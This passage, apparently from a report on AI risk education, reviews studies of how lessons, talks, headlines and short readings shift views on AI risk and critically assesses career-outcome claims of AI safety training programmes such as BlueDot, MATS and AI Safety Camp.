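Other school reforms have changed adult beliefs. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni, Yuyu Chen and colleagues studied new politics textbooks that Chinese provinces introduced in different years between 2004 and 2010. They surveyed about 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared students who had used the new books with students from the same province who had used the old ones. Those who had used the new books viewed China's governance more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. The evidence that they also behaved differently was mixed. Arold notes that the largest persuasion rates were about 50%, and that the rate for trust in local government was 47%.

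Students at an elite university may differ from other young Chinese people, and some may have learned which answers are acceptable without believing them. But the study is closer to AI risk than the evolution study in one way, because whether free markets work well is an open question. The textbooks still moved students towards the government's answer. A curriculum that taught pupils that AI will probably kill everyone, or that it certainly won't, might be just as persuasive.

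Arold, Ludger Woessmann and Larissa Zierow used the same approach in Germany, where states ended compulsory religious education at different times. People who went to school after the change were less religious as adults, and prayed and went to church less. They also married less often and earned more, but their political values did not change. Lessons on a contested subject can have effects far beyond the subject itself. Evolution standards had no such effects, but that may not be true of every topic.

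### More schooling and concern about the climate

No comparable study appears to exist for climate lessons. The nearest evidence comes from laws that made pupils stay at school longer. In *Human Capital and Climate Change*, Noam Angrist and colleagues compared Europeans affected by these laws with slightly older people who were not. They found that an extra year of education increased belief in climate change, climate-friendly behaviour and support for most climate policies. It also increased voting for green parties by 35%. This effect is also relative, so a party with 6% of the vote would rise to about 8%.

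The design deals with selection well because the law, rather than pupils' own choice, determined who stayed in school. But it measures the effect of a whole year of school, including its effects on income, reading habits and friends. Many of the people affected left school before climate change was a common topic in class, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of climate lessons. It suggests that education in general makes Europeans more concerned about the climate, despite the gap in concern between educated liberals and conservatives in the United States.

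The result may not hold everywhere. In Thailand, Tanyaporn Chankrajang and Raya Muttarak used differences in the supply of teachers to estimate the effect of extra schooling. They found that the extra schooling led people to take some environmentally friendly actions but had no significant effect on their concern about global warming.

### Graduates of a university climate course

For *The role of climate change education on individual lifetime carbon emissions* (2020), Eugene Cordero, Diana Centeno and Anne Marie Todd surveyed people who had taken a year-long climate course at San José State University at least five years earlier. Most said the course had influenced decisions such as which car to buy or what to eat, and some said it had influenced their careers. The researchers estimated from the survey that the average graduate of the course emitted 2.86 tons less carbon dioxide a year.

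This is about ten times the reduction that researchers estimated for the University of California's course on climate solutions. A longer course may have had a greater effect, and graduates with salaries can make bigger choices than students can. But the study had no comparison group, and people who choose a year of climate classes would probably have bought smaller cars than their classmates anyway. Graduates who felt the course had changed their lives were also more likely to answer the survey. Asking graduates to estimate the course's influence does not solve the problem, because they can't know what they would have bought without it.

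The graduates' accounts of their careers have the same weaknesses. No study with a comparison group appears to have tested whether climate teaching leads people into climate-related study or work.

### Prospects for a similar study of AI

Repeating Arold's study for AI would require places that introduce the subject in different years. England expects to start its new computing curriculum nationwide in September 2028, so no English region would start later and serve as a comparison. American states set their own standards and could provide a comparison if they add AI at different times. Even then, a survey could not begin to show what kind of work the first classes went into until 2038, when a pupil who starts high school at 14 in 2028 will be 24.

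## Tests of how AI risk teaching changes students' knowledge and views

Researchers have studied only the short-term effects of teaching about AI risk. They have surveyed people before and after a talk, a one-day workshop or a semester, and have run larger randomized experiments with headlines and short texts. Most of these studies measured people's views on AI, and few tested whether participants had learned anything.

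### A talk that raised estimates

At the Harvard book talk in March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. People estimated the risk twice by choosing one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The median answer moved up by one range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%, the midpoints of the two ranges. The mean rose by only 6 points. The median of 89 answers is the 45th when they are ranked, so a few people moving above 60% can raise it by 20 points. Most of the audience (54 people) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

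Of the 15 newcomers, who had heard only "a little" about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Newcomers and self-described experts gave similar estimates before the event, but the newcomers' were higher afterwards. Newcomers may have changed their estimates more because more of the talk was new to them, or because they could not think of replies to it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, such as the idea that systems trained on human writing may understand human values better. However, only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, which may be due to chance.

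The audience was also unlike a class, since only four of the 89 people were undergraduates and 13 were retired. Soares co-wrote both the book and the paper, so he was helping to measure the effect of his own talk. The surveys were anonymous, which reduces but does not remove the pressure to give the expected answer. A comparison group, such as the audience at a different book talk, would have shown how much people's answers change when they hear nothing about AI risk.

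People can change their estimates of AI risk in response to an irrelevant argument. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers, polled about 570 Americans in several rounds for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the risk, read one of eleven arguments that AI is dangerous, and estimated the risk again. One of the arguments was a dummy, which consisted only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.

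In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3%. In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, but Soares was there to answer them. This comparison tentatively suggests that teachers who present both sides should pay attention to which side speaks last. AI Impacts did not assign people to the rounds at random and calls the poll "small and scrappy".

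The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising respondents' estimates. It included the accurate claim that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. Respondents' initial estimates were higher, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. A reader of the post suggested that hearing the experts' figure may have pulled respondents down towards it.

### Confidence and learning

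Average confidence at the Harvard event rose from 2.72 to 3.02, on a scale from 1 ("pure guess") to 5 ("firm, unchangeable view"). Among people who had heard only a little about the arguments, it rose by 0.80. The share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. People who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign of greater clarity.

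Some of this increase in confidence may be reasonable, because a person who has never thought about a subject has no basis for an estimate, and an hour of argument provides some. But the survey had no question with a correct answer, and a fluent talk full of mistakes could have raised confidence just as much. A newcomer who chooses 60–80% and then learns how widely experts disagree should become less sure. A question about the median AI researcher's estimate could have shown whether the people who became more confident were also better informed.

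### Headlines and short readings

The largest randomized test of how people's views on AI risk change used news headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 adults in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw five headlines about AI catastrophe, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

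Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, as critics such as van Erven argue. They found no consistent evidence that they do. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The effect did not appear in the third, larger experiment. In every group, people rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

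*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, points out that warnings of extinction could still divert funding or regulators' attention. A course could have a similar problem. Reading five headlines takes a minute or two, but a teacher who spends four weeks on extinction has four fewer weeks for bias and deepfakes, even if students remain concerned about them.

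Field tried longer texts on AI professionals, randomly assigning each of them one of four readings:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarizes the fear that AI systems may pursue the wrong goals
- an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a WIRED article about AI that does not mention extinction, as a baseline

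Participants rated statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but Field found no clear effect from any of the texts and no clear difference between them.

The readings may still have had an effect. Only 87 of the 111 participants reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per reading. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. That is roughly how much the 97% message changed Americans' estimates of scientific agreement on climate change, and far more than it changed their own beliefs. The people who dropped out partway may also have been those who disliked what they were reading. The response rate was about 10%, so the participants may not have been typical experts.

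### Familiarity and concern

Field measured experts' familiarity with AI safety by asking how well they knew certain terms, and those who knew them better tended to be more concerned. One term was "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people. Among experts who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Another term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The correlation between knowing this term and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

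Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, though worried people may also be the ones who seek it out. The link between knowledge and worry could also come from how Field recruited participants. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. They knew the vocabulary and were worried, so including them would create a link even if there were none among the other experts.

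People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

Other groups do not show the same link. In the Harvard audience, how much people had heard about the arguments was unrelated to their estimates before the talk. Among school pupils, the link was reversed. *Artificial Intelligence Competence of K-12 Students Shapes Their AI Risk Perception* (2025) reports that pupils who rated their own AI skills lower had more concerns about nearly every type of risk in the survey. Those pupils were thinking mostly of inaccurate answers, bias, cheating and losing the ability to think for themselves, and skill with a chatbot is different from knowledge of the arguments about loss of control. A teacher therefore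 can't assume that more knowledge will make a class more or less worried.

### Asking students what they learned

The simplest way to evaluate a course is to ask students how much they learned. In *Beyond Prompting*, Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) describe a seven-week course on AI safety at a Japanese university of science and engineering. The class met once a week for three and a half hours, with lectures, guest speakers and group discussions but no programming. Students first learned how machine learning works and ended by planning how to test an AI system for a particular risk.

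Of the 35 students, 19 answered a survey at the end of the course. Sixteen of them said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of learning to reason about ethics and safety, and two said they had not achieved it at all. Sixteen of 19 is 84%, but the share of the whole class could be anywhere from 46% to 91%, depending on the 16 students who did not answer. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to respond, and that they cannot attribute the gains to the course without tests before and after it. One group's project became a peer-reviewed workshop paper, which is better evidence of learning than a self-rating, but only for that group.

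An American course for schools with many students from low-income families has the same weakness on a larger scale. Kuskova, Howell and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools*, report that nearly 180 students in 12 schools, 97.8% of those who started, finished the course. The 122 who answered a survey gave an average rating of 4.65 out of 5 to questions about applying what they had learned and considering different viewpoints. This shows that they liked the course and found it demanding. Students also defined responsible AI at the beginning and revisited their definitions at the end, so Kuskova and colleagues could have checked for change by having independent readers compare the two versions without knowing which came first.

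### Questions, essays and priorities

In *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026), Bergh, Vassar and colleagues tested whether pupils knew which everyday products use AI. They surveyed pupils aged 12 to 17 at three schools before and after a one-day workshop by the charity Day of AI Australia. The share who recognized that Netflix uses AI rose from 38.5% to 65.6%, and for Spotify it rose from 60.5% to 76.7%. The share who thought that a microwave or a calculator uses AI hardly changed, which suggests that pupils had not simply learned to answer "yes" for every product.

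The workshop covered how AI works, bias, deepfakes and privacy, but not loss of control. The before-and-after comparison is also loose, because the surveys were anonymous and Bergh and colleagues could not match the 205 usable ones from before the workshop with the 163 from after it. At one school, 35 pupils did not hand in the second survey. If those pupils were the least interested, the remaining pupils would look better informed than the original group even if nobody had learned anything.

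The best measure of understanding comes from a graduate machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder. In Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari (2025), *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula*, students wrote short essays at the start and end of the semester about what could go wrong with three AI systems, one of which listened to people's voices through their phones for signs of depression. Raters then scored how deeply each essay discussed each issue, from 0 for no mention to 3 for an analysis of how different concerns conflict. A student who wrote only that privacy was a concern would get 1.

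The average depth rose from 1.40 to 1.60, and the 33 students who completed both surveys improved by 0.29 on average. The study had no comparison group, so some of this modest gain could have come from seeing the same questions twice or getting help from a chatbot. The coders also disagreed so often about how deeply students had discussed fairness that Jayapal and colleagues left that subject out of the analysis.

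The same students rated their agreement with 28 statements about AI ethics, and their ratings did not change significantly. They already agreed strongly with some statements at the start, which left little room for change. Their views were also not clearly related to the depth of their essays. The students explained the problems better without moving towards a particular answer, which is encouraging for a course on open questions. A survey of opinions alone would have missed this improvement and made the course look like a failure.

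An earlier study, *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023), shows how the choice of examples can affect what students think is important. Graduate students spent an 80-minute class on a public database of cases in which AI had caused or nearly caused harm. Each student read about ten incidents and studied one closely. Teams then looked for a case missing from the database and submitted a report on it.

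Thirty students answered surveys before and after the class, with no comparison group. Two-thirds said the activity had made them more motivated to take the course. After the class, more students chose safety or accountability as the most urgent value for AI developers, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. Feffer and colleagues suspect this happened because the database contained many incidents such as self-driving car crashes, and because the people responsible had rarely faced serious consequences. A collection with more cases of biased hiring might have moved the class towards fairness. Two of the researchers also taught the course, so students may have wanted to please them.

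### Warnings about persuasive chatbots

Researchers have tested one kind of AI lesson in large randomized experiments, a very short lesson about misuse. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with chatbots instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that people can instruct a chatbot to persuade and that it may present information selectively.

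The warning cut the change in people's attitudes by 48%. Also telling them which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear further difference. People's general trust in AI did not fall significantly, so the warning seems to have made them careful in that conversation without turning them against AI. Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes straight afterwards, so it is unknown whether a pupil who reads such a warning in September would remember it in June.

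Warning people about AI bias can also make them less likely to correct a mistaken belief. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT in conversations meant to correct a misconception they held about economic policy. The conversations changed participants' minds 28% less when a short message said that the chatbot was biased against their party. Lessons about manipulation by AI should therefore give pupils practice with accurate chatbot answers as well as misleading ones, and score them on telling the two apart.

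### Distress, polarization and behaviour

The climate lessons in Ireland raised girls' eco-anxiety, which is a good reason to measure distress in AI courses too, but none of the courses described here used an anxiety questionnaire. The Australian workshop survey came closest, with a question about whether pupils worried that AI would affect their future jobs. Their answers changed only slightly, and the change was barely significant (p = 0.049). The same table reports 15 such tests, so one result like that could easily be due to chance.

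A randomized experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* also measured worry about work. In March 2024, Americans read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or read no date. The political scientist Anil Menon concluded that people's beliefs about automation are "stubborn". This is mildly reassuring about whether a single text alarms readers, but worry about losing a job is very different from fear of extinction, and adults who read one paragraph may react differently from children who take a course.

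A planned school trial in China could provide better evidence. Chen and colleagues (2026) registered the trial, *Cultivating Agency in the AI Era*, in March. They plan to randomly assign about 60 classrooms to either a 45-minute lesson on AI or their usual lessons, then survey about 3,000 pupils in grades 7 and 8 on their attitudes and anxiety within two days and again three months later. This design is much stronger than that of any of the course evaluations, but the lesson is meant to reassure pupils by teaching them to see AI as a tool that adds to human abilities, not as a competitor that will replace them. If pupils become less anxious, that will not show whether they have good reason to feel less anxious, or how a lesson on loss of control would affect them.

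There is even less evidence on polarization. After the class on the incident database, six of the 22 left-leaning students chose accountability as the most urgent value, and none of the other eight did. If political leaning had no effect on the choice, all six would have been left-leaning about 13% of the time, so this could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology and published their data. Their article does not report whether the headlines moved liberals and conservatives further apart, but other researchers could probably check this with the data.

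Behaviour is hard to measure in a course that does not tell students what to do. Hoes and Gilardi recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, but their article does not give the result. Campaigners have studied which messages might mobilize people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilize them, while jobs and children had the most. Teachers need not drop existential risk for this reason, as campaigners might, because a lesson on extinction can succeed without mobilizing anyone.

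The table lists the strongest design these studies used for each outcome. All the randomized experiments with results are in the last column, and no lesson in that column lasted more than a few minutes.

| Outcome | Talk, workshop or course | Short text or message |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Jayapal and colleagues: rated essays before and after, 33 students | Not measured |
| Estimate of the risk | Kestin and Soares: before and after, 89 adults | Hoes and Gilardi: randomized, 10,800 adults |
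| Confidence in the estimate | Kestin and Soares: before and after, 89 adults | UC Merced: randomized, but about when AI will replace jobs |
| Distress | Bergh and colleagues: one question on job worries, unmatched surveys before and after | UC Merced: randomized, worry about losing a job |
| Polarization | Feffer and colleagues: before and after, 30 students split by politics | Not reported |
| Behaviour | Not measured outside coursework | Orchinik and Rand: randomized, choice of a charity after talking to a chatbot |

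## Follow-up studies of careers after AI safety courses

Organizations that teach AI safety to adults have followed their students for longer than a semester, because many of their courses exist to bring people into the field. They look up or survey former students and report how many now work on AI safety, but it is much harder to find out how many would have done so without the course.

### BlueDot's 2022 course

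In 2022 BlueDot Impact received 450 applications for its course on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and offered places to 342 people. It later searched for them online and surveyed them in January 2024, and found that 123 were working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when it accepted them.

BlueDot reports this as 37% of the 342, though 123 ÷ 342 is 36%. The denominator is the number of offers, and BlueDot did not know in 2022 who attended each session or did the readings, so some of the 123 may have skipped much of the course.

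Getting from the headline figure to the course's own effect takes two subtractions:

1. Eighteen people already worked on AI safety. Without them, 105 remain, or 31% of the 342.
2. Of those 105, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. Without them, 20 remain, or 6%.

The remaining 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot compared their plans from January 2022 with what they had done since, read their survey answers, and judged that most of them would not be in the field without the course. But in its conclusion BlueDot attributes all 20 to the course, so 6% is the upper end of its own estimate.

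The true share could be higher, because some of the 85 might have given up on their plans if BlueDot had turned them down. It could also be lower, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a person curious enough to apply for an alignment course might well have entered the field anyway during the boom that followed. The 6% is far more than the 0.04% of pupils whom full coverage of evolution may draw into the life sciences, but those pupils had not applied to study evolution.

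The difference matters to anyone paying for such courses. At BlueDot's figure of about £440 per student, 342 places cost about £150,000. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 people who entered the field, or £7,500 for each of the 20.

BlueDot could have checked its estimate by searching online for the 108 applicants it rejected. The course would deserve little credit for the 36% if 30% of the rejected applicants had also gone into AI safety, and possibly a lot if only 5% had. Even then, part of the gap would presumably exist because BlueDot accepted the more promising applicants.

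### Introductory courses and research fellowships

BlueDot accepted 76% of applicants to an introductory course. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs fellows with experienced AI safety researchers, made offers to about 120 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme, or about 5%. A fellowship that selective would have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing, so its success rate can't be compared with that of an introductory course.

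In 2024 MATS surveyed people who had attended its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment, including 29% who were doing independent research, which is not necessarily a job. The response rate was 46%, so there were about 157 alumni. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who did not reply were doing so, to 90%, if all of them were.

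MATS also asked alumni about its influence on their research, and 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. Including "possibly" makes this figure weaker evidence of influence, and the most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. The stipend was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and 30% said they would have attended without it, which suggests that many fellows were already committed. Someone prepared to do months of unpaid research would probably have looked for another way into the field.

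MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and received 123 responses. It treats the results as an upper bound on its impact, since successful and engaged alumni are more likely to reply. When asked how the fellowship had helped them, 32 respondents named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills make a person more useful, but a reference may only help one good candidate get a job ahead of another.

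AI Safety Camp is somewhere between a course and a fellowship. Participants work in teams on a research project with a mentor for a few weeks. The organizers commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research, whose directors had attended the camp. Holton and Yagudin received survey answers from only 24 people, about 10% of all participants, so they also traced the careers of 101 people from three of the camps.

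Excluding work from their camp project, 21 of those 101 people had published something on AI or AI safety after the camp but nothing before it. Holton and Yagudin then left out people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. Four of the 24 survey respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't respond, the share falls to 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin's final estimate was 5 to 10%, but they acknowledged that the camp attracts people who are already interested and might have entered the field anyway.

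| Programme | People covered | Definition of success | Share who succeeded | Share credited to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 course | 342 offered a place | Working roughly full-time on AI safety | 36% | Up to 6% |
| AI Safety Camp, three camps | 101 participants | First publication on AI or AI safety | 21% | 8% |
| MATS, first four programmes | 72 of about 157 alumni | Alignment work, paid or independent | 78% | Not estimated |

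The two attempts to separate the programme's effect from its participants' existing plans removed most of the headline figure. The remaining 6 to 8% is based on judgements about individuals by people with links to the programme.

### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked what 17 training programmes, including BlueDot, MATS and AI Safety Camp, had published about their results. None had published data on a comparison group, not even a follow-up of rejected applicants. When programmes discussed what would have happened without them, they relied on participants' opinions.

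Only two of the 17 programmes gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, two published caveats next to their main figure, and one gave the full cost of each successful outcome. None had defined success before a course began, so they could choose whichever measure looked best afterwards. BlueDot, for example, advertised that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining an impactful role or giving the number of graduates. Thomas-Walters estimated that at least $70 million had gone into such programmes.

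Thomas-Walters also pointed out that placing a graduate in a job adds to the field only if the graduate would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. None of the programmes had published evidence on the second condition, which they would have to ask employers to get. This condition matters more as the number of graduates grows, and Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026. If employers have plenty of good junior applicants, an extra one may change who gets the job without changing how much research gets done.

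### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposed a method called regression discontinuity, which compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it. Many programmes score their applicants and have to reject good ones. A programme could use its old records like this:

1. Find the score that separated accepted from rejected applicants.
2. Take the applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed.
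3. Use public profiles to see who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision.
4. Compare the two groups.

Suppose 60% of applicants who narrowly got into a programme work on AI safety, compared with 45% of those who narrowly missed. The programme's estimated effect is then 15 percentage points, although its headline figure would be 60%. This comparison is fair if applicants near the cutoff are nearly interchangeable, and some evidence suggests they are. When a senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and reassessed them later, the average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. A gap of a few tenths of a point between two applicants therefore means very little.

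The main difficulty is that cohorts are small. Detecting a 15-point difference reliably would take about 170 people on each side of the cutoff, and many programmes admit only 12 to 60 at a time. Thomas-Walters therefore suggested pooling data from several programmes. Programmes would also need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their data this way.

Another problem is that someone rejected by one fellowship may attend another. The comparison would then measure how much better the first fellowship is than the alternative, which would understate the value of having fellowships at all.

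Admitting qualified applicants by lottery would give stronger evidence. In Poland, researchers randomized admission to two oversubscribed programmes that help women into technology jobs. A year after completion, one had raised employment in technology by 15 percentage points and the other by 11. Randomized trials of career programmes are therefore feasible, at least where applicants far outnumber places.

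### How the programmes replied

Ryan Kidd of MATS answered that the fellowship exists mainly to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not only to place people who would otherwise never have been hired, though Kidd said that many alumni fit that description too. This is a reasonable aim, and BlueDot makes a similar claim about its 85. A six-month head start is a small part of a forty-year career, but it is a sixth of the time available if only the next three years matter. Measuring this effect still requires a comparison group, because alumni can only guess when they would otherwise have found a job. Thomas-Walters noted that programmes could compare how long accepted and narrowly rejected applicants took to get their first job in the field.

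A more serious objection is that a few exceptional people may account for most of a programme's value. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps on AI safety, thought that the best three in a group of fifteen often achieve more than the other twelve combined. Comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff would not measure the programme's effect on those three, since they were never close to rejection. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for finding a job but less so for founding an organization, which can depend on meeting the right collaborator. One MATS graduate wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without the fellowship. This comparison can therefore help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but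 not whether the programme should exist.

Kidd also explained that volunteer mentors choose the fellows at MATS and want to work only with the best. This is a good argument against a lottery. In the Polish study, mentors picked people who gained more from the programme than randomly chosen applicants would have, so ignoring their judgement could reduce what fellows gain. But looking up past applicants does not require any mentor to accept a different fellow.

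Because of the mentors' role, MATS has no single final cutoff. In the 2026 round, about 600 applicants reached the last stage, where each mentor's stream ranked its own applicants. Most received no offer, so comparing the 590th applicant with the 610th would show very little. A better study would compare the last person accepted on each mentor's list with the first person on the waiting list, then combine the results across lists.

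The last reply was that there is too little time. Kidd expects human-level AI within a few years, and the most important results of a fellowship take 6 to 18 months to appear. This is a reason not to start a long trial, but researchers could still study people who applied in 2022 or 2024, whose results are already available. This would take some staff time and would not weaken any future group of fellows. If only a few years are left, funders also have less time to recover from spending money on a programme that doesn't work.

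ML4Good, which was not among the 17 audited programmes, responded to the critical article by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good offers free eight-day residential bootcamps, with one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy. It said the assessment included the survey's response rate, an attempt to account for people who had not replied, the full cost per outcome, and caveats next to the main figure. It had chosen its measures of success before surveying alumni, but after running the bootcamps. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort. Most of the audited programmes had published less than this.

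### Graduates who join AI companies

In all these figures, any job in AI safety counts as a success, including jobs at the companies building the most advanced AI. A course meant to reduce the danger from AI may therefore supply those companies with capable staff.

Three alumni of the first four MATS programmes described their work as being on "AI capabilities", meaning making AI more powerful. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a company builds a model's general abilities, though one of them also worked on alignment. The third was supporting start-ups meant to improve AI safety. MATS reports that only 1.4% of respondents worked on capabilities, but that figure leaves out two of the three, who answered too late. AI Safety Camp's organizers also list jobs, internships or contracts at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among its results.

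These are small numbers, and somebody has to do safety research inside the companies, since they control the most advanced systems. But it isn't always clear what counts as "safety work". For example, people in the field disagree about whether training models on human ratings of their answers has made AI safer on balance, because it also made chatbots more useful and so more profitable. Holton and Yagudin say they are assuming that more AI safety research is good and that the camp does no harm.

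Alumni surveys could record people's employers separately from the work they do there. In MATS's 2025 results, the share of respondents linked to a leading AI company ranges from 50% to 100% across cohorts, and the share linked to an AI safety organization from 83% to 100%. Many people must be in both categories, so the figures do not show how many work on safety and how many help to build more powerful models. A follow-up a few years later would also be useful, because someone hired for safety research can move to another team.

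### Students who never took a course

Most students will never apply to MATS, but AI may still influence what they study. Many young people see it as a threat to their job prospects, though they may not change their plans because of it. Neither the worry nor a change of plans is evidence about the effects of teaching, since a student who drops computer science because chatbots can write code may never have had a lesson on AI risk. Even students who say that AI changed their choice of degree can't know for certain what they would have chosen otherwise.

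Exam entries in England record which subjects pupils chose. Entries for GCSE computing, an exam pupils usually take at 16, rose from 79,135 in 2022 to 93,980 in 2024. They then fell to 89,610 in 2025 and 83,330 in 2026, according to Ofqual's *Provisional entries for GCSE, AS and A level* (2026). The 2026 fall was 7%, although the number of 16-year-olds had grown by 1.2%.

Myles McGinley, the head of the exam board OCR, suggested that AI might be putting pupils off GCSE computing, according to Tes' *AI may repel students from taking GCSE computing, exam board boss warns* (2026). But when entries rose by 12% in 2023, Educate Magazine's *First digital GCSE to launch in 2025* described pupils as fascinated by technologies such as generative AI. Since people have used AI to explain both a rise and a fall in entries, these explanations need more evidence than the entry figures.

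The timing gives McGinley's suggestion some support. Pupils generally choose their GCSE subjects in year 9, at 13 or 14 (Kenney, 2026, *GCSE computing entries drop by 10,000 in two years*). Those who took the exam in the peak year of 2024 would have chosen before ChatGPT existed, and those who took it in 2025 were the first to choose after its release. But French entries also fell by 5.5% in 2026, while entries for statistics, another subject close to AI, rose by 11.9%. Some schools may also have stopped offering computing. At A level, which students usually take at 18, computing entries rose by 3.5%, slightly less than the 4.3% growth in the number of 18-year-olds.

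The fall cannot be a response to the extinction warnings of September 2026, because these pupils had chosen their subjects more than two years earlier. It is also unlikely to show an effect of teaching about AI risk, because England's new computing curriculum had not begun and the entry figures don't record which pupils had been taught about it. Researchers could test for such an effect by giving lessons on AI risk to year 9 classes in randomly chosen schools before pupils pick their subjects, then comparing how many pupils choose computing in those schools and in the others.

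## Designing and evaluating an AI risk course

Nobody appears to have published a randomized trial of a whole course on AI risk. Course designers therefore have to combine a few small studies of AI teaching with findings from other subjects, and should keep track of which findings come from other subjects. Climate change is the best subject to borrow from, because several teams have reviewed the research on how to teach it.

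### Reviews of climate teaching

*Identifying effective climate change education strategies* (Monroe, Plate and colleagues, 2017) screened 959 records and kept 49 studies that had tested some form of climate teaching. It found that personal relevance and active methods were common to good environmental teaching on any topic. Four other practices seemed particularly useful for a controversial subject: having students compare their views in discussion, putting them in contact with scientists, addressing misconceptions directly, and running projects in the school or community.

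The ideas in this list are plausible but unranked. Monroe and colleagues relied on each study's authors to explain why a programme had worked, and those authors had sometimes designed and taught it themselves. Some of the individual studies are still informative. In one, students who discussed the material learned more, but listening attentively without talking was not linked to learning. In another, 16- and 17-year-olds who discussed climate change for ten weeks tended to avoid disagreeing with each other, so a teacher can't assume that opposing views will come up unprompted.

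*Effectiveness of climate change education* (2025), a meta-analysis of 53 studies in schools, found average gains of 0.77 standard deviations in knowledge, 0.39 in attitudes and 0.36 in behaviour. These estimates are probably too high. In 35 of the studies, researchers only compared the same pupils before and after the lessons, and just nine studies had a comparison group with no climate lessons. Studies with disappointing results also seem to be missing from the journals, and adjusting for this lowered the gain in knowledge to between 0.62 and 0.71.

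Chen (2026) found even larger effects of science teaching on climate knowledge (1.08) and attitudes (0.88). It had only three results for climate action, with a margin of error (−0.63 to 1.32) too wide to be useful. Only the knowledge figures matter much for an AI risk course, because AI risk is an open question and the course has no correct attitude to aim for.

### Six design choices

The table gives six choices for an AI course and the evidence for each. Most of it comes from other subjects.

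| Choice | Finding behind it | Origin of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sort claims into settled and open before teaching them | Many teachers misjudge how far scientists agree, and present settled science as disputed | Climate change |
| Show the spread of expert views | Two opposing quotes distort people's picture of expert opinion, even when they have seen the numbers | Films and economics |
| Teach how the systems work before the risks | Lessons that include the basics raise knowledge more | Climate change, with some support from AI teaching |
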